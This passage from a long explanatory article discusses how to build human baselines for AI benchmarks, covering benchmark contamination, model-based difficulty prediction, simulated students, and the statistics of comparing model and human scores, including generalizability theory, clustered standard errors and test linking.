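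The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers have, intentionally or not, trained models on puzzles like those in its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style and solve them, then check the solutions with a program and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, so a secret test puzzle would probably resemble something in the training data even if nobody had leaked it.

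Its evidence is a fragment of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation had given the model grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC material. But the model could have learned the colours from the published puzzles or the many programs that display them, so the fragment doesn't show that the model trained on generated puzzles or that such training raised its score.

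Comparing a practised model with first-time human solvers measures whether a trained system can beat newcomers. This helps show whether the system can do the task, but is weak evidence of whether it learns as quickly as people do. In the earlier example of learning across siblings, people had a 50% chance of solving their first sibling and a 69% chance of solving their fifth. A model that scores 62% would beat the newcomers by 12 percentage points and lose to the practised people by 7.

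The foundation concludes that secret test puzzles have to differ in kind from the published ones. New siblings from a published template don't, so an evaluator would have to keep some templates secret too. Like secret hand-built tasks, secret templates would help detect practice on published tasks. For example, if people score 60% on both published and secret templates, but a model scores 85% on the published ones and 65% on the secret ones, the published templates are about 1.1 Rasch units easier for the model than the secret ones, even though both are equally hard for people.

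## Can AI models replace human test-takers in setting difficulty?

For some kinds of test, AI models can sort items from easy to hard fairly well. They can't yet reliably estimate the success rates that a human baseline needs, because their errors are often large and can only be measured by comparison with people's answers.

Evaluators try to replace human test-takers with models because a model can answer a thousand new sibling items in the time it takes to recruit one participant. Benchmark developers and test makers have used a single reference model whose score defines the difficulty, programs that predict difficulty from an item's text, and language models that imitate students.

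### Tuning a generator to one model

Choi and colleagues used a reference model to set the levels of their puzzle benchmark, NOLLI. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Pick the generator settings that might change the difficulty, such as the number of cells already filled in a Sudoku.
2. Generate 100 puzzles for each level and give them to Gemini 3 Flash.
3. Compare its scores with the targets of 75% for easy, 50% for medium and 25% for hard, allowing 10 percentage points either way.
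4. Change the settings and repeat until every level is in range and neighbouring levels are at least 10 points apart.

For Sudoku, the loop ended with 41 filled cells at the easy level, 38 at medium and 33 at hard. Gemini 3 Flash solved 81%, 52% and 23% of the English versions.

A few of the 24 sets of fresh puzzles fell outside these ranges, but with only 50 puzzles per set, two or three would probably have done so by chance even if every true rate had exactly matched its target.

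Choi and colleagues define "hard" as hard for Gemini 3 Flash, and they report no results from people. In one task, the solver has to identify a relative from a conversation and give the Korean word for that relative. From the easy level to the hard one, the chain of relations shrinks from four or five steps to two or three, while the irrelevant small talk grows from 15 lines to 112. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 77% to 31%, but Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 59% to 77%. Korean speakers who skim the small talk might also find the hard version easier.

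That reversal is unusual. Leaving out the three weakest models, accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard in 85% of the combinations of model and task. But the size of the steps carries over much less well than their order. Choi and colleagues repeated the loop for four tasks with other reference models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are the results for the English cipher puzzles they tuned to DeepSeek:

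| Level | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82% | 73% |
| Medium | 55% | 11% |
| Hard | 21% | 6% |

The levels get progressively harder for both models, but the step from easy to medium is about 1.3 Rasch units for DeepSeek and 3.1 for Gemini. If two language models differ this much, there is little reason to expect people to match either of them.

Choi and colleagues freeze the settings within each version of the benchmark, so the existing levels stay valid as models improve, but they become less useful for telling strong models apart. GPT-5.5 already averages 85% over all tasks and levels, compared with 52% for the reference model. Tuning the generators to GPT-5.5 would make the puzzles roughly 1.7 Rasch units harder for it, and harder for people by some unknown amount. "Medium" would still mean a 50% average for the reference model, but any human results from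 the old version would no longer apply.

An evaluator could run the same loop with people, but every round would need 100 new answers per level. It takes fewer human answers to space out the levels using a model, then test people once on the finished levels to get the baseline.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

Exam boards have a different reason to avoid trials with people, since every trial exposes secret questions. Researchers have therefore trained programs on old questions of known difficulty to predict the difficulty of new ones. Some programs use features such as sentence length, while others use a language model's numerical representation of the text.

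Peters, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Based Approaches to Item Difficulty Modeling in Large-Scale Assessments*, reviewed 37 articles that compared such predictions with difficulties estimated from real test-takers. The errors in this table are root mean square errors, which give large misses extra weight:

| Measure | Studies | Best | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real difficulty | 17 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
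| Error in the share of people who succeed | 6 | 17 points | 27 points | 22 points |
| Error in Rasch difficulty | 8 | 0.35 | 1.30 | 0.74 |

An error of 0.74 Rasch units means that an item with a predicted success rate of 50% could easily have a true rate of 32% or 68%. Even these figures overstate accuracy, because Peters and colleagues took the best value of each measure from each study, even when different programs produced those values.

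The correlation of 0.87 comes from Razavi and Powers (2025), who worked with more than 5,000 mathematics and reading items for American children from kindergarten to Grade 5. They had GPT-4o assess features of each item, such as the number of steps or the quality of the wrong options, then trained conventional prediction programs on its assessments. This correlation leaves a typical error of about half the standard deviation of the difficulties. If that standard deviation is one Rasch unit, about two-thirds of items with a predicted success rate of 50% would have a true rate between 38% and 62%. That would be useful, but if all the grades share one difficulty scale, part of the correlation may come from identifying which items are meant for older children.

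Medical exams are at the other end of the range. In a 2024 competition, 17 teams predicted the difficulty of questions from the US medical licensing exam. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports that the winner's error was 0.299 on the competition's scale. Guessing the average difficulty for every question gave an error of 0.311, which was enough for 16th place among 43 entries. In *Item Difficulty Modeling Using Fine-Tuned Small and Large Language Models*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) later beat the winner's error with small language models trained for the task, while GPT-4 struggled.

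One explanation is that the exam's writers follow strict rules against padding, misleading details and grammatical clues. These rules improve the questions, but they also remove the surface differences a program could learn from.

Siblings from a template are an even more extreme case, because nearly all their text is identical. In the engineering course's velocity problems, changing one word raised the difficulty by 1.3 Rasch units. A program that had learned from ordinary exams to rate long sentences as harder would predict about the same difficulty for both versions.

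Predicting difficulty from text also requires human data. Peters and colleagues suggest training on about 1,000 items whose difficulty is already known from people's answers. An exam board has such items in its archive, but someone who has just invented a puzzle has none.

### Asking models to act as students

If a language model can imitate the people who would take the test, it can estimate difficulty without such an archive. The most encouraging results come from *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from NAEP, a US national assessment that publishes the share of pupils who got each question right.

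When researchers asked models to estimate the share of pupils who would answer a question correctly, the estimates barely correlated with the real shares (−0.14 to 0.14). They then had a model answer each question as 300 simulated pupils, with 75 below the basic level, 105 at the basic level, 75 proficient and 45 advanced. They used the share of simulated pupils who answered correctly as the prediction. Combining three of Google's Gemma models gave correlations of 0.75 in Grade 4, 0.76 in Grade 8 and 0.82 in Grade 12.

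Those are impressive figures for a method with no training on pupils' answers, but I would expect somewhat lower ones on new questions, because the three models had been the top performers on these same questions. The simulation is also sensitive to details that should not matter. In a smaller experiment, Acquaye and colleagues gave every simulated pupil in a class the same first name, and the Grade 12 correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 depending on the name. The simulated pupils' most common wrong answer also matched the real pupils' on only 31% to 47% of questions, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing.

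In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) got much worse results. They asked more than 20 models to predict question difficulty on four exams covering medicine, English reading, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The average rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.28, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44. The predictions also fell within a narrow range and underestimated how hard the questions were.

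When Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak students, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than 1 percentage point. GPT-5, for example, went from 95.8% to 95.7% on the English reading questions. Models apparently have trouble imitating students who don't know an answer that the models can produce. Among the third of medical questions that people found hardest, more than 90% of the models solved 70%.

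This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The Gemma models did well as simulated pupils partly because they still got questions wrong. Gemma-2-9B solved only 72% of the NAEP questions, whereas Qwen2.5-32B solved 93% and was less accurate at predicting what pupils in Grades 4 and 12 would find hard. Acquaye and colleagues also described what pupils at each level can do, while Li and colleagues deliberately left the models to infer what a weak student is like. More capable models therefore don't automatically improve this method, but evaluators can keep using older open models.

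Drawing on earlier research, *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) warns that lower accuracy alone doesn't make a simulated student realistic. The student also has to miss the questions that real students miss.

Using many models only partly solves this problem. Li and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another more than with people, so they share errors that averaging can't remove. If a substitute model rates items as easy because language models find them easy, it will set the human baseline too high on the items where the tested model does well. The comparison would then understate the model's lead over people.

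Models do better when they compare items than when they rate them one at a time. Xiong and colleagues showed open models pairs of medical questions and asked which was harder. They turned the verdicts into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Rasch model:

P(A judged harder than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

These scores, combined with other features of the questions and the models' own answers, reached rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.49 on two medical exams. The winner of the 2024 competition reached 0.25 on the first exam. Direct ratings from the much stronger Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the open models. The open models are more practical for secret templates because an evaluator can run them without sending the items to another company.

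### Telling siblings apart

These results are all for sets of varied questions. Predicting which of two siblings is harder is more demanding, and the only direct evidence here comes from a physics course. In *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) gave students exams with problems from 20 generated families. They also had 17 open language models solve every sibling in 13 of the families.

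Within families, the correlation between the models' success rates and the students' ranged from −0.37 to 0.54, with an average of about 0.11. The test was harsh because most siblings had only 5 to 20 answers from students, so much of the apparent variation between them was luck. By a rough calculation, even a perfect predictor would have reached a correlation of only about 0.5.

The models were more useful for finding faulty siblings. In one family, students did worst on three problems about a ring attached to a rod at the pivot, which were also among the four hardest for the models. The models often left out a correction that this arrangement requires, and students may well have done the same. In another family, the models' answers showed that one problem didn't make clear where a fall began and ended. Students had asked about the same ambiguity during the exam.

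The models were mediocre at detecting uneven families. Students' results varied significantly in three of the 13 families. The models flagged two of those three, but also flagged two families in which students' results did not vary significantly. Liu and colleagues sensibly recommend using the models to screen items before a person reviews them.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Someone might reply that a substitute only has to put items in the right order. Most of these studies test little else, since a correlation ignores any constant error. Here is an invented case in which two substitutes both have a perfect correlation with people:

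| Level | People | Substitute A | Substitute B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| Medium | 75% | 85% | 45% |
| Hard | 60% | 75% | 20% |

Suppose a new model solves 65% of the hard items, 5 points more than people do. Using substitute A as the baseline instead of people would put the model 10 points behind, and using substitute B would put it 45 points ahead.

Either substitute would work for building difficulty levels. Ranking the items correctly by difficulty is also enough for choosing a varied set to try on people, or for spotting a sibling that looks out of place. But claiming that a model is better or worse than people requires the actual human success rate, which a ranking doesn't provide. People need to answer at least a few of the items to fix the scale.

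### Combining people with a predictor

The natural compromise is a mixed design in which people answer a random sample of siblings and a predictor, corrected to match their results, estimates the difficulty of the rest. The idea dates back to at least 1988. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Mislevy from that year on using information about items to calibrate them more precisely when there are few answers.

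The predictor can use the generator's settings, the text, a model's answers or all of them. The evaluator runs it on every sibling and then uses the tested ones to fit a line:

human difficulty = a + b × predicted difficulty + leftover error

The constant a corrects a predictor that makes everything look too easy, and b corrects predictions that are too close together. Suppose people's answers give a = 0.6 and b = 1.5, and the predictor gives an untested sibling a difficulty of −0.4. The corrected difficulty is 0.6 + 1.5 × (−0.4) = 0, so a person of ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving it. The uncorrected prediction gives 80%.

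How much this helps depends on how well the predictor works *within* the family. The leftover error has a standard deviation of s × √(1 − r²), where s is the within-family spread and r is the correlation between predicted and human difficulty among siblings. For a family with a spread of 0.5:

| Correlation among siblings | Leftover error | Typical range for a predicted 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no useful predictor) | 0.50 | 38–62% |
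| 0.3 | 0.48 | 38–62% |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 39–61% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 41–59% |
| 0.87 | 0.25 | 44–56% |

A correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual difficulty barely narrows the range of difficulties a sibling might have. If each run draws many siblings at random, the evaluator may as well use the family average from the human sample instead of the predictor. The predictor is more useful when a run contains only a few siblings, or when the evaluator has filtered them so they are no longer a random sample.

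To test whether the predictor is worth using, the evaluator should set aside some of the human-tested siblings at random before fitting anything. The evaluator must set aside every answer to those siblings, because otherwise the predictor would be fitted to other people's answers to the same items it is tested on. If the predictor will have to cover new families, the evaluator should also hold out entire families, because success on familiar families is weak evidence of success on new ones.

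The evaluator then compares predicted and observed success rates on the held-out siblings:

- **Average error.** With 20 held-out siblings and 20 people for each, this has a standard error of about 3 points, so the check can easily miss a bias of 5.
- **Typical error for one sibling.** Some of the gap is luck in the human results. With 20 people and a success rate of 70%, luck alone accounts for about 10 points. If the typical gap is 14 points, the predictor's own error is about √(14² − 10²), or 10 points.
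- **Improvement over the family average.** The evaluator should repeat the comparison using the family average as the prediction for every sibling. Many entries in the medical competition would have failed this test.

If a predictor passes, the evaluator can refit it on all the human data, including the held-out siblings. When the predictor relies on a language model, the evaluator should save that exact version of the model, since a newer one may rate the same siblings differently and would need to be checked again.

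## How many people and how many items does a comparison need?

Comparisons often need more siblings and fewer people than one might expect. In the invented example below, testing 100 people on questions drawn from ten siblings per family measures the gap between people and a model more precisely than testing 1,000 people on the same sibling.

### Where luck enters the gap

The gap is the model's score minus the people's score, averaged over the same families. If an evaluator repeated the whole comparison, the gap would change for several reasons:

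- The model may lead on some templates and trail on others, so other templates would give another average.
- Each side may draw siblings that are harder or easier than usual.
- Another sample of people might be stronger or weaker.
- People and models sometimes fail items they usually solve, and solve ones they usually fail.

When people and the model get different siblings, these sources of luck are roughly independent, so their variances add up:

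variance of the gap = G²/F + H²/(F × h) + M²/(F × m) + P²/N + E²/A + E²/B

- F is the number of families, and G is the standard deviation of the model's lead from one family to another.
- h and m are the numbers of siblings per family that people and the model get. H and M are the standard deviations of success rates among siblings, for people and for the model.
- N is the number of people, and P is the standard deviation of their personal success rates.
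- A and B are the total numbers of answers from people and from the model, and E is the luck in a single answer.

The difficulty of the families does not appear, because a hard template lowers both scores. Only differences in the model's lead matter.

In an invented example, a test has 20 families, and success rates vary among siblings with a standard deviation of 10 points for both people and the model. If people and the model each get a different sibling from each family, the choice of siblings adds an error to the difference between their scores, with a standard deviation of √(10²/20 + 10²/20), or 3.2 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 6 points. With ten siblings per family for each, the margin is about 2 points.

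To calculate the full margin, suppose also that G is 10 points, P is 15 and E is 45 (roughly the chance variation in one right-or-wrong answer at a success rate of 70%). Each person answers one item from every family, and the model gives 1,000 answers in total.

| Part of the variance | 100 people, 1 sibling per family | 1,000 people, 1 sibling per family | 100 people, 10 siblings per family |
|---|---|---|---|
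| Choice of families | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| People's siblings | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Model's siblings | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Choice of people | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Luck in people's answers | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Luck in the model's answers | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 20.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| 95% margin for the gap | 8.8 points | 8.2 points | 6.6 points |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely narrows the margin, and an unlimited number would only bring it down to 8.1 points, because the term for people's siblings, H²/(F × h), doesn't contain N. Extra people show more precisely how hard those 20 siblings are, but the evaluator wants to know how hard the families are.

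### Generalizability theory

This reasoning comes from generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out in a 1972 book. Older test theory treated a score as a true value plus a single error term, while generalizability theory splits that error into parts with separate causes.

The theory has two stages. A *G study* (for "generalizability") collects data and estimates each source of variance, such as H and P. A *D study* (for "decision") puts those estimates into the formula with different sample sizes to see which designs are precise enough. The table above is a D study with invented inputs. An evaluator could estimate real ones by fitting the hierarchical model described earlier to data from a pilot study.

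The evaluator also has to decide what would count as repeating the study. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no answer is right for every study, because the choice depends on how people will use the scores. For generated tasks, a repeat could keep the same siblings, draw new siblings from the same families, or use new families as well. If the evaluator makes a claim only about these 20 families, the G²/F term drops out, and the margin in the last column falls from 6.6 to 4.9 points. To make a claim about logic puzzles in general, the evaluator has to keep that term and also needs the 20 templates to resemble a fair sample of logic puzzles, which can't be checked with the formula.

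The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a similar distinction for AI tests. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) separates *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

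For an ordinary exam, the wider population of items exists only in theory, but a generator lets anyone draw another random sample from the same family.

### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator who doesn't want to estimate every term can use *clustered standard errors*, which treat related answers as a group instead of as independent evidence. When every family has the same number of answers, the calculation is short:

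1. For each family, subtract the people's success rate from the model's.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of these 20 gaps.
3. Divide it by √20.

The clustered standard error accounts for the choice of families, the draw of siblings and the luck in the answers. It does not account for the choice of people, because the same people answered items from every family and a strong sample would shift all 20 gaps together. To include it, the evaluator can divide the variance of people's total scores by the number of people and add that to the square of the clustered standard error. This counts some of the luck in people's answers twice, so the interval will be slightly too wide.

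In the example with ten siblings, the clustered standard error is about 3.0 points, or 3.4 if it also accounts for the choice of people. Treating all 3,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.8 points and a margin of error of 3.5 points instead of 6.6.

Errors of this size occur in real evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared the two methods on MGSM, which contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled.

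Twenty families are also a small sample. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred datapoints, and in a clustered analysis the families are the datapoints. A common correction for 20 families is to multiply the standard error by 2.09 instead of 1.96, which widens the margin from 6.6 to 7.0 points. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library designed for clustered and paired evaluation data, so evaluators don't have to program this themselves.

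### Should the model answer each item many times?

Running a model repeatedly on the same item is usually not worthwhile if new items of the same kind can be generated easily. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. About 80% of the time, a model either passed all five runs on a problem or failed all five, so repeating a problem revealed little. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model. The researchers used a setting that makes answers less random than in many evaluations, and repetition would help more at settings that make answers more random.

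Zhou and colleagues also calculated the best number of runs per problem from the cost of a new problem and the cost of a new run. If new problems cost nothing, one run per problem is best. In the example, the model's 1,000 answers are therefore better used on 50 siblings per family, once each, than on one sibling per family 50 times. A few repeats still help distinguish hard siblings from chance failures.

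The best balance between new questions and repeats differs between tasks. NIST describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. Adding new questions would therefore improve the accuracy estimate relatively more on the table task, and adding repeats would help relatively more on the logic task.

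If a language model marks the answers instead of a program, it introduces error that adding items or people cannot reduce. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 such judgements and found that judges differ in which AI systems they favour. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, scores from a single judge could not reach the usual standard of reliability with any number of questions. Having the judge choose between two answers, in both orders, almost removed this problem, although the judge chose the answer shown first more often. A judge biased towards AI writing would skew every comparison with people in the AI systems' favour, so checking answers with a program is safer where possible.

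### Three designs

People and the model can take the same siblings, different siblings drawn at the same time, or siblings drawn years apart. The designs differ in what cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

| | Same siblings | Different siblings, same families | Fresh siblings years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the families | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels if nothing has changed |
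| Luck in the draw of siblings | Cancels if siblings vary alike for both | Remains | Remains |
| Choice of people | Remains | Remains | Remains, and affects every later comparison |
| Luck in the answers | Remains | Remains | Remains |

When both sides take the **same siblings**, the two sibling terms in the formula become

(H² + M² − 2 × r × H × M) / (F × h)

where r is the correlation, among siblings, between people's success rates and the model's. If r is 1 and H equals M, a hard sibling costs both sides the same number of points, and the gap doesn't move. Otherwise some sibling luck remains. This is the margin from sibling luck alone with one sibling in each of the 20 families:

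| Correlation between people and model | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 0.9 | 2.0 points |
| 0.5 | 4.4 points |
| 0 | 6.2 points |
| −0.5 | 7.6 points |

A high correlation doesn't guarantee a small margin. If the model's success varied by 20 points and people's by 10, the margin would be 4.4 points even with a correlation of 1.

Differential item functioning between people and models lowers the correlation. In the generated physics exams, it may have been only about 0.2 within families, even after allowing for the small number of students per problem. Sharing siblings would then reduce the margin from 6.2 to just 5.5 points. With a negative correlation, sharing siblings makes the comparison *less* precise. (None of this matters for a claim about those exact siblings, because nobody would redraw them.)

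Two groups of people usually agree much better about what is hard. Brennan (2013), in *Standard Errors of Measurement of the Difference in Group Mean Difficulty Levels*, gives an artificial example in which groups of 6 and 12 people answer the same ten items. The items' success rates correlate at 0.90 between the groups, and redrawing the items gives the gap a standard error of 5.3 points. Without that correlation, as when each group has its own ten items, it would be about 14. Redrawing the people as well raises the standard error from 5.3 to 12.1 points. The 95% margin is then about 24 points, slightly more than the gap itself. (The note's text gives that gap as 25 points, but the scores in its table work out at 22.5.)

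With **different siblings from the same families**, the correlation no longer matters, and drawing more siblings reduces the effect of chance differences in their difficulty. Using the same families for both sides still helps. If average success varied by 20 points from one family to another and each side had its own 20 families, differences in family difficulty would add a margin of error of about 12 points.

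This design also protects against results that depend on a few unusual items. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that psychologists who repeat an experiment use a new, comparable and often larger sample of test materials, as well as a new sample of people.

When the model gets **fresh siblings years later**, the formula is the same, but the human part of the error is fixed. In the example with ten siblings, the people, their siblings and their answers alone contribute a margin of about 4 points, which later testing on models cannot reduce. If the participants were a weak sample, every model will look better than it should by the same amount. That error cancels when an evaluator compares two models, but not when the evaluator compares either one with people. It is therefore worth including more siblings and people in the original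 study than a single comparison would justify.

The delay can also introduce a systematic error. Someone may have edited the template, or the puzzle may have become popular, so that today's adults would do better than those in the study. The formula doesn't divide this error by a sample size, because larger samples don't reduce it.

### Linking an old study to a new one

Exam boards have the same problem every year, because their questions change but scores must keep the same meaning. Haertel (2004), in *The Behavior of Linking Items in Test Equating*, explains that scores from different sets of questions must often be put on a common scale. This is often done by giving the new group some old items along with the new ones. *Educational Measurement* (2025) lists this among its standard designs as "nonequivalent groups with anchor test".

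Suppose an evaluator keeps ten items from the original human study. Their average difficulty was 0, the same as that of the other siblings in the study, and the average participant had an ability of 0. Years later, a new group of people takes those ten items and some new siblings:

1. The evaluator calibrates all the items on the new group, again setting the average ability to 0.
2. The retained items now have an average difficulty of −0.3. They haven't changed, so the new group must be 0.3 units stronger than the old one.
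3. The evaluator adds 0.3 to every difficulty from the new study, to put it on the old scale.
4. The new siblings had an average difficulty of −0.1, which becomes 0.2. They are harder than the old siblings, although the new group got more of them right than the old group had on the old siblings.
5. By the Rasch formula, the average person in the original study would have a 45% chance on a typical new sibling, instead of 50%. That is the corrected baseline.

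The link depends on the retained items being as hard as before, which is no longer true if they leak. Suppose they have appeared on a website, and this alone makes them 0.5 units easier for the new participants. Their average difficulty is now −0.8, so the evaluator concludes that the new group is 0.8 units stronger. The new siblings then seem to have a difficulty of 0.7, and the baseline falls to 33%. Any model tested on them looks 12 points better against people than it should.

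A simple graph called a *delta plot* can reveal some leaks. It compares each retained item's difficulty in the two groups (Michaelides, 2006, *Effects of misbehaving common items on aggregate scores*). A leaked item will usually stand apart from the rest, and the evaluator can stop using it for the link. But if all ten items leaked to the same extent, they would still line up, and the plot would look normal.

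Even an unbiased link is imprecise. If each retained item becomes randomly easier or harder by about 0.3 units between the studies, the average of ten items will be off by about 0.1 units (0.3/√10), or roughly 2 percentage points. Adding participants won't reduce this error, because it depends on the number of retained items. Michaelides and Haertel (2004), in *Sampling of common items*, point out that this error can be the largest source of error in a group's average score.

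Retained items have to stay the same, so they also lack the main protection of generated ones. The evaluator should show them only in supervised sessions and never send them to a commercial model. The alternative is the recheck described earlier, which retains whole families and draws fresh siblings each time. If the within-family spread is 0.5 and each study draws ten siblings from each of the same five unchanged families, chance in which siblings are drawn would give the link a standard error of about 0.1 units. No individual item would have to stay secret, though people could still have practised on the template.

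### What to report

Many published evaluations leave out basic statistics. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once, and between 46% and 67% reported uncertainty of any kind.

Guidance has improved since 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report the uncertainty of the human baseline. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks with a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comment on the draft until the end of March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommended reporting standard errors or intervals, choosing the number of items by power analysis (a calculation of how large a sample must be to detect a given difference), and using statistically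 robust human baselines.

The Network also suggests numbering versions so that a change in the first number marks a major change in the evaluation's design. For a generated test, any edit to a template or its settings should count as a major change.

The Network wrote its guide for evaluators who use existing tests, so anyone who generates items has to add the details about siblings. Here is what a report on the invented example could state, supposing that the model came out 4 points ahead:

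| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Generator version and settings | Version 2.0.0, with the settings file attached |
| Seeds | 1–200 for people, 201–400 for the model |
| Families | 20, with a description of how the evaluator chose them |
| Siblings per family | 10 for people and 10 others for the model |
| People | 100, each answering one sibling per family |
| People per sibling | About 10 |
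| Model answers per sibling | 5 |
| Within-family spread for people | 0.5 Rasch units, or about 10 points |
| Gap, for similar families in general | +4 points (95% interval −3 to +11) |
| Gap, for these 20 families only | +4 points (95% interval −1 to +9) |
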